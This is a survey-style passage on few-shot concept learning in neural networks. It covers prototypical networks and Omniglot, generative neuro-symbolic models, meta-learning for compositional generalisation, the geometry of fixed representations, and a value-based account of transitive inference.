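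### Practice in episodes

Researchers call each practice problem an episode. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) divide an episode into demonstrations, queries and targets. In one-shot classification, the demonstrations are the labelled examples, the queries are the unlabelled images and the targets are the correct labels.

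Prototypical networks, which Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced in 2017, are a simple case. To build an episode, the training program picks, say, 20 characters at random from the background set and uses one drawing of each as a demonstration and others as queries. The labels change from one episode to the next, so remembering a character's earlier label doesn't help the network.

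The network, f, turns an image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. The prototype of character k, written cₖ, is the average of the points for its examples. With one example, it is simply that example's point. The probability that a query x shows character k depends on the distance d between x's point and each prototype:

P(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / ∑ⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

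If there are three characters and the distances are 1, 3 and 4, the nearest gets a probability of about 84%. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize −log P(correct character | x) across many episodes. This moves drawings of the same character closer together and drawings of different characters farther apart.

The network's weights stay fixed during the test. The network gets one image of each of 20 characters from unfamiliar alphabets, computes a point for each, and matches the query image to the nearest point. It learned beforehand which differences between drawings matter, and all it learns about a new character is the position of one point. A prototype theorist might accept that point as a very simple concept if the space around it is well organised for characters the network never practised.

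### How the score depends on the practice

By 2018, prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% on a version of the Omniglot test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) explained in *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report on the dataset's first three years, why this figure is not comparable with the 4.5% for people. Other researchers had made the test easier by drawing the 20 characters from different alphabets. They had also enlarged the background set from 30 alphabets to 40, and rotated each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to make three more. Lake and colleagues therefore retrained a prototypical network under conditions closer to the original.

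| Characters in the background set | Characters in each test problem | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800, from 40 alphabets with rotated copies | From different alphabets | 4.0% |
| 3,856, from 30 alphabets with rotated copies | From one alphabet | 6.0% |
| 964, from 30 alphabets | From one alphabet | 13.7% |
| About 146, from 5 alphabets | From one alphabet | 30.1% |

When the 20 candidates come from different alphabets, such as Korean and Sanskrit, a network can rule out many of them by overall style without comparing their details. But the table suggests that this shortcut was not the main reason for the low error rate, because the network still made only 6.0% errors within one alphabet when the background set included rotated copies. Removing the rotated copies more than doubled the error rate, although the test problems were just as hard. It also made the practice problems easier, because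 single alphabets without rotated copies have too few characters for the earlier 60-way problems, so the network practised on 20-way problems instead.

Training on a letter A turned on its side gives the network more practice at telling shapes apart, but no information about how people write. The network evidently needed a lot of this practice. The amount of practice seems to have mattered more than its format. The convolutional network from the 2015 study, which had never practised one-shot problems, did about as well as this network when trained on 30 alphabets and better when trained on five.

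BPL had made only about 4% errors with five alphabets, but it used pen recordings and a built-in model of strokes, so the comparison is little evidence about neural networks in general. The table shows that this network's skill at matching characters depended on training with a great many of them. Someone who saw only the network's 4.0% score could easily have concluded that it had learned what makes two drawings the same character.

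Lake and colleagues also objected that even a perfect score would demonstrate only one use of a concept if the network was trained only to discriminate between characters. They therefore concluded that discriminative learning could not by itself explain human concepts.

The missing uses shouldn't be counted as failures, though, because a prototypical network has no output for drawing and so has never been tested on it. Its internal points may or may not contain enough information for another network to draw from. People succeed at both tasks, but that doesn't settle how they do them. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes an experiment in which people saw a single object and freely drew others of the same kind. Their drawings varied widely but had a lot in common, which suggests that one example had given them a rich idea of the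 category. The same review sets out a rival view that people learn new visual categories quickly because they already have features that are good for telling things apart.

Some of the networks in the 2019 report could draw new examples of a character. Lake and colleagues thought these examples tended to vary too much or too little, or to lack clear strokes, and doubted that they would pass a visual Turing test. This was expert opinion, since nobody had yet run such a test on those networks. No new system had attempted all five tasks.

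### A drawing program with networks inside it

Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, tried to handle most of the five tasks with one model. Like BPL, their generative neuro-symbolic model (GNS) represents each character as a program for drawing it, but GNS uses neural networks for many of the program's steps.

The program draws one stroke at a time on a canvas. One network takes the current canvas as input and gives probabilities for where the next stroke will start. Another produces the stroke's path, point by point. An ordinary graphics routine then adds the stroke to the canvas, and a third network gives the probability that the character is finished. Because the networks receive the canvas at every step, each stroke can depend on everything drawn so far. In BPL, by contrast, strokes are largely independent except for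 how they join.

The three networks learned from the pen recordings of the 30 background alphabets. BPL's designers specified that a stroke may start at the end of an earlier one or partway along it, but no one built this rule into the networks. Other parts stayed symbolic: the division of a character into strokes, the order of steps in the program, the distinction between a character and a particular drawing of it, and the graphics routine. GNS also finds a program for a new image much as BPL does.

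Feinman and Lake tested GNS on recognising characters, parsing them into strokes, drawing new examples and inventing characters freely. They left inventing a character for a given alphabet to later work. On the original recognition test, GNS made about 23 errors in 400 trials (5.7%), while BPL made 13. The prototypical network's error rate was much higher, at 13.7%, but it had learned only from images, whereas GNS had learned from pen recordings.

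The results for the other three tasks are only qualitative. For parsing, Feinman and Lake showed 27 drawings of three characters beside the strokes people had actually used. On one character, GNS found the right structure in all nine drawings and BPL in seven. The new examples GNS produced mostly look convincing, but some strokes meet untidily, a problem BPL prevents with explicit rules for joining strokes. GNS's invented characters look more complex and more varied than those from BPL's basic model, and it can produce them without the extra machinery BPL needed. Feinman and Lake acknowledged that such judgements are subjective and proposed visual Turing tests as a next step.

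The GNS paper also reports the probability that the model assigns to images of new characters. GNS had a better average score per pixel than two purely neural models, but its images were 105 pixels wide and theirs were 28 and 52. Neighbouring pixels are easier to predict from one another in a larger image, so the better average is weak evidence that GNS models handwriting better.

GNS therefore has one measured success and three plausible ones. It is good evidence that a model can learn how strokes relate to each other without a designer listing the possibilities. But the program already contained the assumption that characters consist of strokes, so GNS is not evidence that a network can discover this.

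### Learning from one image and nothing else

*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) describes a method that uses no background training. It fits ten overlapping oval clouds (Gaussian distributions) to the inked pixels of a single image. Each cloud roughly covers one piece of the character. Sampling new points from the clouds gives a thicker, fuzzier version of the character, called its abstracted Gaussian prototype.

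To compare two characters, the method counts the points in each prototype, A and B, that have a close neighbour in the other:

S(A, B) = matched points − 1.4 × unmatched points

The method takes the smaller of the two matched counts, adds the unmatched points of both prototypes, and tries a few shifts and rotations to line the characters up. Zou and Kurtz chose the number of clouds and the weight of 1.4 by trying several values on a validation set, so other characters had a small influence on the method. They do not claim that it starts without assumptions, since it assumes that a few local pieces can summarise a character.

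The method was right 71.0% of the time when the 20 characters came from one alphabet, and 84.2% when they could come from any. The 71% is not much better than the 61% achieved by a simple measure of distance between images in the 2015 study, but it is about the same as the score of the prototypical network that had practised with five alphabets. The trials differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that practice with five alphabets had given that network little beyond what careful matching of shapes could provide.

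The drawing results are more surprising. Zou and Kurtz generated 500 prototypes from each given character, trained a small image-generating network on them, sampled new images from the network and thinned the lines. Twenty judges compared the results with human drawings and identified the machine's work 57.5% of the time for new examples of a character, 52% for new characters in an alphabet and 47.5% for free invention. BPL's figures were 52%, 49% and 51%. For free invention, the method started from characters of several alphabets because it had no stored knowledge to generate characters from.

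Zou and Kurtz concluded that judges could not tell the machine's drawings from human ones. The judges' accuracy averaged 52.3% over the three tasks, which is consistent with guessing. But they scored above chance on new examples (p = 0.04), the task that depends most directly on having understood the character in the image. With only 20 judges, the experiment could also have missed a modest ability to spot the machine's drawings on the other tasks.

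Even so, a method that used no pen or stroke sequence and had no experience of handwriting came close to fooling the judges. This weakens the case that a system needs something like a drawing program to pass a visual Turing test. Parsing would be a better test of whether a system has such a program, because a set of clouds has no stroke order or direction. Zou and Kurtz considered parsing less central to the challenge and did not attempt it.

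### Practice at combining words

Episodes can also give a network practice at combining things it knows. Lake and Baroni (2023) used them this way in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, the study of coloured-disc languages described earlier, and called the method meta-learning for compositionality. They claimed that an ordinary network trained with this method meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge about systematicity.

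The test language has four colour words, including "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue, and three operations. "Fep" repeats the disc before it three times. "Blicket" puts one disc between two copies of another, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Longer instructions combine these operations, as in "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.

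Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new questions. They gave exactly the right sequence of coloured discs 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Random guessing would be right less than 3% of the time. In about a quarter of their errors, they treated every word as a colour and gave one disc per word.

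The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights, trained on 100,000 episodes that each had their own randomly generated language. It received the study examples and the question as a single input and output the discs. Its weights were fixed during the test, so it could learn the new language only from the study examples. The network from the best training run answered every question correctly when Lake and Baroni took its most probable answers. When they sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% on longer answers.

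The scores of 82.4% and 80.7% are close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human mistakes. During practice, they replaced some of the correct answers with the kinds of mistakes people make, at about the rates people had made them. This was a sensible way to model human behaviour, but it makes the similar scores less impressive. The network's perfect score on its most probable answers is better evidence of what it could do.

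The network's practice in combining words mattered. Lake and Baroni also trained a network of the same design on episodes in which the question always repeated a study example, so it learned only to copy. They scored each model by the log probability it gave to people's actual answers, so scores nearer zero are better. The copying network scored −1,586, and the one that practised combining words scored −358. Because the networks differed in what they had practised, this supports inferring learning from success. However, a rule-based model that had the correct grammar and made human-like mistakes scored −357, so we cannot tell from people's answers on this test whether they think more like the network or more like a set of explicit rules.

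The method also worked on SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one of its tests, a learner sees "jump" only on its own and must then carry out commands like "jump around right twice". A network with ordinary training got 99% of these commands wrong, compared with 0.2% for one that had practiced with changing word meanings. But the second network failed every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than any in training, so practice at using new words in familiar structures had not taught it to build longer ones.

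### Does the practice leave the test untaught?

The test language had a set of three operations that was new to the network, but it drew on the same pool of words and colours as the earlier languages. Those languages also had three operations each and answers of up to eight discs.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the training languages with the 200 that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress during training. In 179 of the 200, the set of operations had already appeared in training under other names. A network could do well on those by recognising the familiar set and working out which word named which operation.

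This objection is strong for the 200 languages but much weaker for the one that people learned, because Lake and Baroni excluded from practice any language that differed from it only in its words and colours. The network cannot have memorised that language's set of operations, but Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that it could still have practised each operation separately.

A more damaging criticism is that the network can fail on languages and operations well within the range it practised. Goodale and Mascarenhas also closely studied one question that differed by a single colour word from one the network answered correctly. They tried it with every assignment of words to colours, and the network gave the intended answer in only 46% of cases. Accepting a second reasonable reading of the instruction raised this to 70%.

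Brenden Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might be causing the failures. Shuffling the examples raised the figures to 64% and 86%, so order explained some of the failures but not all. The network's success also depended on which colour it had seen only on its own. Even with shuffling, it gave the intended answer 76% of the time when that colour was red and 41% when it was yellow. The rules don't depend on the colour, so a learner that had grasped them should have done equally well with both.

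The network could not even copy an answer from the study examples when that answer came from an operation that produced fewer than two discs or more than eight. The failure with nine discs may be due to a limit on output, since the network had never practised producing so many. Such a limit does not explain the failure with one disc, because the network had practised naming single colours.

Woydt and colleagues found similar trouble when they reran the 200 languages, asking each question ten times. In the worst case the network was right 41% of the time, largely because it took a word meaning "twice" to mean "three times". The only study example with that word also contained the word for "three times". They argue that a person would at least have suspected that the two words differed. They suggest that the network made the mistake because it answers in one pass and cannot check its guess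 about a rule against the examples. If they are right, a version that could check might do much better, and the errors would be weaker evidence of what the network had learned.

Irie and Lake defend the general approach, arguing that researchers had underestimated neural networks by training them for one thing and testing them on another. Training a network to predict the output for familiar commands gives it no incentive to handle new combinations, so its failure to do so shows little about what networks can learn. Training on episodes provides both the incentive and the practice. This is a good answer to the claim that networks cannot learn to combine parts at all, but it does not address the complaint that the resulting skill is narrow. Irie and Lake do not claim that it does, and they expect a network that has practised one kind of problem to fail on very different kinds.

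Lake and Baroni had already accepted much the same limit in 2023. They wrote that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, though they also reported some success with rules absent from practice. Neither side expects the skill to extend far beyond the practice, but they disagree about whether such a limited skill meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The failures within the practised range make it hard to say that it does, even if the challenge is only about behaviour.

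*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method from invented words to puzzles on coloured grids. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip over, and any object next to a grey diagonal grows upwards. The network sees examples of each rule alone and of each pair of rules, and must then predict what happens to a green L-shape beside a grey diagonal. None of the three-change combinations in the test appeared in training. Averaged over four ways of dividing the combinations between training and test, the network got 86.7% of the grids exactly right.

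Mondorf and colleagues also tested the network with parts of the training removed. Accuracy fell only to 75.3% without the examples of single rules, but to 21.0% without the examples of pairs, with large differences between the four divisions. If the network represented each change separately and could combine them freely, removing the single-rule examples should have lowered accuracy more. It seems to have learned mainly how to add a third change to a pair it had seen, which is real generalisation, but less than the headline score suggests.

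The same study also tested a larger language model, with eight billion weights, which its developers had already trained on many grid puzzles. It solved 0.7% of the three-rule problems at first, and 78.2% after further training on the study examples from the test puzzles. These scores don't show whether the model already had the necessary skills and lacked only the habit of combining them in this format, or acquired the skills during the extra training.

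People learned the disc language without any practice episodes, which Goodale and Mascarenhas take as a sign that people already think systematically. Irie and Lake suggest that ordinary life may provide the practice. Children soon need to use a new word in new phrases, and preschool children can infer the result of combining two visual changes, while infants apparently cannot. The idea is plausible, but in 2024 Irie and Lake knew of no successful network that had learned from episodes resembling a childhood. The adults in the 2023 experiment had spent decades combining words, but they had to transfer that skill to rows of coloured discs, whereas the network had practised only on coloured discs.

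## How a fixed representation supports new categories

A network trained only to sort photographs into familiar categories can often tell new categories apart after a few examples, even if it has never practiced few-shot problems and none of its weights change. All the learning then happens in a read-out, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, measured how well this works and developed a mathematical theory of when it does. They proposed that people can learn a concept from a few examples if those examples produce similar activity in the brain's higher visual areas, so that the concept occupies a compact region in the space of possible activity patterns.

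### Coatis and numbats

Sorscher and colleagues' main network was ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. They chose 1,000 other categories from the same database, including the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and the numbat, a small Australian marsupial. They showed the network a few photographs from each of two new categories and recorded the activity of the 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. Like a prototypical network, the read-out assigned a new photograph to the category whose average activity was closer to the activity that photograph produced.

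Averaged over all pairs of new categories, the read-out was right 98.6% of the time with five examples of each category and 92.0% with one, compared with 50% for guessing. With five examples, the same read-out was right about 66% of the time when applied directly to the pixels and about 56% when applied to an untrained network with random weights.

The test was easier than it may seem. The read-out only had to choose between two categories, and most pairs, such as gorillas and pepperoni pizzas, had little in common. The network had also trained on similar animals, including badgers. Numbats have striped backs and coatis do not, so one feature for striped fur might be enough to separate them. The scores are strong evidence that the representation separates most new categories, but weak evidence that it contains much information about any of them.

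The read-out also worked without example photographs. Sorscher and colleagues took a word-embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in text. Using the 1,000 familiar categories, they found the rotation, shift and change of scale that best matched the names to the centres of the corresponding image categories. They then transformed the names of the new categories in the same way and used the results in place of averaged photographs. The read-out was right 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than with one photograph.

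This result rules out some shortcuts, such as matching a leafy background to one in an example photograph, because there was no example photograph. It also suggests that the position of a category's region reflects how the category relates to others. But the word model's training text mentioned coatis, so the category was new only to the vision network.

### The error formula

The theory treats the activity patterns of a category as a cloud of points with a roughly ellipsoidal shape. Suppose the read-out has seen m examples each of categories 1 and 2 and now receives a new example of category 1. The probability that it chooses the wrong category is

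error = H(SNR)

where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio and H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. H is 50% at 0, about 16% at 1 and about 2% at 2. The main terms of the ratio are

SNR = ½ × [S + (R₂²/R₁² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D₁m) + O₂/m + O₁)

R₁² is the average squared distance of category 1's points from their centre, and R₂² is the same for category 2. S is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R₁². D₁ is the dimension of category 1's cloud of points, and O₁ and O₂ are overlaps, explained below.

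The numerator measures how much closer the new example typically lies to the right average than to the wrong one. With one example per category, the new example's squared distance from the right example averages 2R₁², because both points scatter around the same centre. Its squared distance from the wrong example averages R₁² + R₂² plus the squared distance between the centres. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by R₁² gives S + R₂²/R₁² − 1.

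S is the signal, and the rest is the bias. The bias is negative if category 1 varies more than category 2, because two examples of a varied category may lie far apart. The bias can have a large effect when there is only one example. The read-out for two kinds of flower, prairie gentian and plumbago, recognised new gentians 87% of the time but new plumbagos only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The bias shrinks as the read-out averages over more examples, so the formula divides it by m.

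The bottom of the fraction is the noise. Dimension measures how many directions a category varies in, giving more weight to the directions in which it varies most:

D = (∑ rᵢ²)² / ∑ rᵢ⁴

where rᵢ is the cloud's radius in direction i. A cloud with four equal radii has a dimension of 4, but one with squared radii of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a dimension of only about 1.6.

A category is easier to learn from few examples when its members vary in many directions. Each example differs from the category's average in some direction, and so does the new photograph. If the category varies in only a few directions, these differences will sometimes align and sometimes oppose each other, so the distance between the example and the photograph is unpredictable. If it varies in many directions, the two differences are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the distance hardly changes from one photograph to the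 next.

Overlap measures how much a category varies along the line between the two centres. When the two radii are equal, overlap equals S times the share of the category's variation along that line.

Suppose two categories have equal radii and S = 0.5. Without overlap, the SNR is 0.25 × √(D₁m). With one example, a dimension of 50 gives an SNR of 1.77 and an error of about 4%, while a dimension of 5 gives an SNR of 0.56 and an error of about 29%. Now suppose that, in the 50-dimensional case, 4% of each category's variation lies along the line between the centres, twice an even share. Both overlaps are then 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

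| Examples per category | Dimension 50, no overlap | Dimension 5, no overlap | Dimension 50, overlaps of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 29% | 15% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 11% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 4% |

More examples can make up for a low dimension, but they cannot remove the error due to overlap. Even with unlimited examples, when the averages match the true centres, new photographs still vary along the line between those centres, and some fall closer to the wrong one. A read-out that accounted for the shapes of the clouds could tilt its boundary and avoid many of these errors, but it would need enough examples to learn the shapes. When Sorscher and colleagues tried such a read-out, it did about as well as simple averaging until it had more than about eight examples.

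The formula closely predicted the errors on real photographs. Sorscher and colleagues compared the pixels with ResNet50's last hidden layer and found that the network had moved almost all the categories further apart, increased their dimension and reduced their overlap.

Errors in much newer networks also come from the direction in which categories vary. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) studied the fixed representations of vision, language and audio models. With the vision model DINOv3, a read-out based on averages over many examples picked the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories 85.5% of the time. When they rotated each category's cloud at random around its own centre, accuracy rose to 100%. The rotation preserved the size and shape of every cloud and the position of every centre, but the clouds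 no longer tended to stretch towards other centres.

Each cloud stretched mainly towards a few rivals, often with related meanings. In a language model that predicted the next word of children's stories, the rivals of "cookie" included "food" and "delicious". A prototype theorist would expect a cookie to be near other foods, but "delicious" is a word that might appear in a similar place in a story, not a kind of thing that a cookie resembles. Closeness in this space partly reflects what is useful for predicting text, so a compact region for "cookie" need not be a concept of cookies.

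### What the read-out contributes

Only the read-out changed, so the learning of the new category happened there and not in the network. But the read-out only averages and compares, so it can succeed only if the representation already places pictures of coatis close together. Its poor results on pixels and on the untrained network confirm that it needed a good representation.

The network may have only rich general features, such as detectors for fur, stripes and snouts, and this is harder to rule out. The region for coatis would then be compact simply because coatis share many of these features. Much of Sorscher and colleagues' evidence fits this explanation. They describe the trained network as a fairly general-purpose feature extractor, and they found that new categories had much the same geometry as the ones it had trained on. Networks that had learned without category labels also did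 well.

On this explanation, the network learned the features during its original training, and the examples established where coatis fall among them. That may be enough for a simple prototype of a coati, but it is little evidence of a concept that combines freely with others, because the read-out can only tell coatis from numbats.

Researchers had already debated how much of few-shot learning consists of reusing old features. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a popular method from 2017, looks for initial weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few small steps. An inner loop adapts the weights to the examples in each practice task, and an outer loop improves the initial weights so that this adaptation works better. MAML might succeed through rapid learning, in which the network's features change to suit each new task, or the initial weights might already provide good features,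 so that only the last layer has to change.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested these possibilities on photographs from five new categories at a time, where guessing is right 20% of the time. A network trained with MAML was right 46.9% of the time after one example of each category and 63.1% after five. When only its last layer could adapt, it was still right 46.3% and 61.0% of the time. They then trained a network in which only the last layer adapted, removed that layer for the test, and classified photographs by comparing their features directly. This network was right 48.0% and 62.2% of the time. On these tests, at least, nearly all of MAML's success came from reusing features.

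They also compared ways of training the features, using the same direct comparison at the test.

| Training | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary classification of the training categories | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| None (random weights) | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| All practice tasks at once, without separate outputs | 26.5% | 34.2% |

The untrained network scored 32.9%, much better than the 20% expected from guessing, so 32.9% is the score to subtract when estimating what training contributed. For MAML with one example, this lowers the estimated contribution from about 28 percentage points to about 16.

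Feature reuse may work less well when the new task is very different from the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a later method that adapts the features instead of the last layer, outperformed MAML when the test came from a different dataset. Changing the features helps more when the old ones do not suit the new pictures. Raghu and colleagues mainly studied new categories from the same datasets as the practice ones, so their conclusion is best supported for those cases.

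### Training on many tasks

The last row of the table shows that training on many tasks can produce worse features than no training. The network in that row used the same five outputs for every task, so an output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in another. It was probably trained to give contradictory answers for the same pictures.

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) gave each task its own output and found that training on many tasks could produce representations that generalise well. Their example is berries that differ in colour and shape. Suppose a learner can tell red from blue after training only on round berries. If changing the colour moves its internal activity in the same direction for every shape, the same rule will work for long berries. Johnston and Fusi call such a representation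 abstract. If each unit instead responds to one combination, such as red and round, the learner will have to relearn the colour distinction for each new shape.

Johnston and Fusi used artificial stimuli with five underlying variables, comparable to colour and shape. One network scrambled these variables into a pattern with nearly 200 dimensions, and a second network learned yes-or-no tasks from that pattern. Each task divided the space of variables in two with a randomly placed flat boundary. Johnston and Fusi then trained a simple linear decoder on a new yes-or-no task, using stimuli from one half of the space, and tested it on stimuli from the other half.

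A decoder that worked directly on the tangled pattern did well in the half where it had been trained and much worse in the other. When the second network had been trained on only one task, the decoder did poorly in both halves, because the network had discarded most of what that task did not require. When the network had been trained on eight tasks, the decoder was right more than 90% of the time in the half where the decoder had not been trained. With nine tasks, a stricter decoder that had to estimate the value of a variable explained over 80% of the variation in that half, even though the network's training tasks had only required identifying which side of a boundary a stimulus was on.

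Training a read-out on one half of the stimulus space and testing it on the other helps to separate the read-out's contribution from the network's. With a rich enough representation, a read-out can learn almost any way of dividing up the stimuli, so its success on more stimuli of the same sort shows little about how the network organises them. But it cannot learn from one half of the space how the network represents the other, so if it succeeds there, the representation must follow the same pattern in both.

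Abstract representations emerged because the tasks all depended on the same variables. A network can solve ten tasks with flat boundaries in a space of five variables together by representing each variable once. Johnston and Fusi also tried tasks that cut the space into blocks and assigned each block to "yes" or "no" at random. Networks that practised only these tasks did not form an abstract representation of the variables. But networks that practised 15 tasks with flat boundaries still formed one when they also had to learn 45 of the random tasks.

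Two theoretical papers support this account. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which any learner that performs enough tasks of this kind optimally must form such a representation. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, showed that such a representation is also best for a linear read-out that must learn many related tasks. A network can therefore learn to represent a variable that nobody labelled for it, provided its tasks depend on that variable.

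In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) looked for similar representations in people and networks that had to combine rules. Each instruction combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four response rules, giving 64 combinations. One was to press a button with the left index finger if both stimuli were red. People practised four combinations that covered all 12 rules. They were then right 84.2% of the time on the other 60, compared with 87.7% on the practised ones and 25% for guessing.

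The networks practised simpler tasks before facing all 64 combinations.

| Practice | Accuracy on three-rule combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Single rules | 31.5% |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92.2% |

Ito and colleagues also measured parallelism, the degree to which changing one rule, such as from "both" to "either", moves the activity in the same direction whatever the other rules are. Parallelism and accuracy rose together during practice, with a correlation of 0.88, and the researchers concluded that abstract representations directly helped the networks to generalise. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because almost anything that grows with practice will correlate with accuracy. Adding practice on single rules to practice on pairs raised accuracy from 70.6% to 92.2% without significantly increasing parallelism, so something else must have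 contributed to the improvement.

Brain scans of people doing the task also showed parallelism, in different regions for different kinds of rule. It was modest, averaging between 0.15 and 0.29 in the regions where it was statistically significant, on a scale where 1 means the directions match perfectly.

These studies mostly test new combinations or new questions within a single domain. *A multitask model of concept learning and generalization* (Muller and Piantadosi, 2024) proposes a network that learns one vector for each concept from observations in several domains, and can then apply knowledge from one familiar domain in another. This comes closer to the idea that a concept has many uses. However, Muller and Piantadosi have described the model only in a one-page abstract without numerical results, which is not yet evidence that the approach works.

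### Similar accuracy, different geometry

Sorscher and colleagues applied their read-out to recordings from macaques looking at pictures of 64 computer-generated objects. The recordings came from V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, and from the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage. With five examples, the read-out was right 69% of the time using V4 activity and 84% using inferotemporal activity. On the same pictures, it was right 80% of the time with AlexNet, an older network, and 93% with ResNet50. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly the best possible accuracy. The monkeys themselves did not have to learn these categories from five examples, so the results show what a brain area could learn from this activity, but not that monkeys learn this way.

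Accuracy was similar in the networks and the macaques, but the geometry differed. In the networks, the dimension of a category rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the last ones. In the macaques, it fell between a simulated early visual area and V4, then rose again in the inferotemporal cortex.

St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, used brain scans of eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. To reduce noise, they based most of their analysis on a network trained to predict the scans. Few-shot accuracy improved from early to later visual areas because the centres of the categories moved further apart relative to the categories' spread, even though the categories' dimension tended to fall. In image classifiers, accuracy improved across the early layers mainly because dimension increased, and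 only the last layers resembled the brain.

Unlike Sorscher and colleagues, they found no late rise in dimension. The difference may be due to the species or to the method, since each measurement in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons.

A lower-dimensional representation has an advantage that few-shot tests do not measure. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, explain that it allows a linear read-out to separate more familiar categories with the same number of neurons. A brain may therefore give up some ease of learning new categories to keep more familiar ones apart. St-Yves and colleagues suggest another possibility, that high-dimensional representations amplify the random variation in brain activity. Both explanations are speculative, but they show why two learners with the same few-shot score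 might differ on other tasks.

In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether people learn like a simple read-out on a fixed representation. Seventy people learned to tell apart pairs of unfamiliar three-dimensional objects, with 64 pairs in all. Each image showed one of the two objects from a new viewpoint, and people received feedback on their answers. Their average accuracy was 65% after one image and 87% by the hundredth.

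Lee and DiCarlo compared people's learning curves with those of 2,408 models, each of which combined a fixed layer of an image classifier with a simple rule for adjusting a read-out. The best models predicted human learning well, but none explained all the consistent patterns in people's behaviour. According to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, people learned faster than even the strongest models when there were fewer than ten examples, the range the geometric theory is meant to explain. The learning curves alone do not show whether people have a better representation than any of these networks or get more out of each example than a simple read-out can.

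## Transitive inference and counting

A simple linear read-out can also pass a test that psychologists long regarded as a sign of logical thought. In this test, called transitive inference, a learner finds out that A ranks above B and B above C, and must then choose between A and C, which it has never compared.

Jean Piaget believed that children could not make transitive inferences until they were about seven. Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso suspected that younger children understood the logic but forgot the premises. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, a review, describes how they trained children thoroughly on pairs of rods of different lengths, using four pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E) instead of two. With two pairs, a child could answer correctly by remembering that A was always the taller rod and C never was.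 Using four pairs lets the experimenter ask about B and D, which the child never saw together and which were each the taller rod in one pair and the shorter in another.

Experimenters test animals in the same way, using arbitrary pictures or smells instead of rods and rewarding the animal for choosing the higher item. Pigeons, crows, rats and monkeys all choose B over D. Because transitive inference is a textbook form of deduction, it was natural to read this as evidence that animals reason. When Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers reported on monkeys in 1977, they called their paper *Are monkeys logical?*

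Others thought that past rewards could explain the choices. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* describes a cognitive school, which holds that choosing B over D requires an internal representation of the ordered list, and an associative school, which holds that links between stimuli, responses and outcomes are enough. The simplest associative account fails because B and D earn a reward equally often if the animal sees every pair equally often and always chooses correctly, but a learner can still prefer B to D without deducing anything.

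### Choosing B without a rule of transitivity

Suppose a learner stores one number for each item, its value, and compares two items by subtracting their values. For each taught pair, it tries to make the difference equal to 1:

v(A) − v(B) = 1
v(B) − v(C) = 1
v(C) − v(D) = 1
v(D) − v(E) = 1

The values 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 satisfy these equations, and so do 10, 9, 8, 7, 6. The solution with the smallest sum of squares, called the smallest-norm solution, is 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. A learner that starts with every value at zero and makes small corrections will reach this solution. Each correction raises one item's value by as much as it lowers the other's, so the values always add up to zero.

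B's value is now 1 and D's is −1, so the learner prefers B. Its choices are consistent with the rule that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. This is because the learner gave each item a number and numbers are already in order, not because it has the rule.

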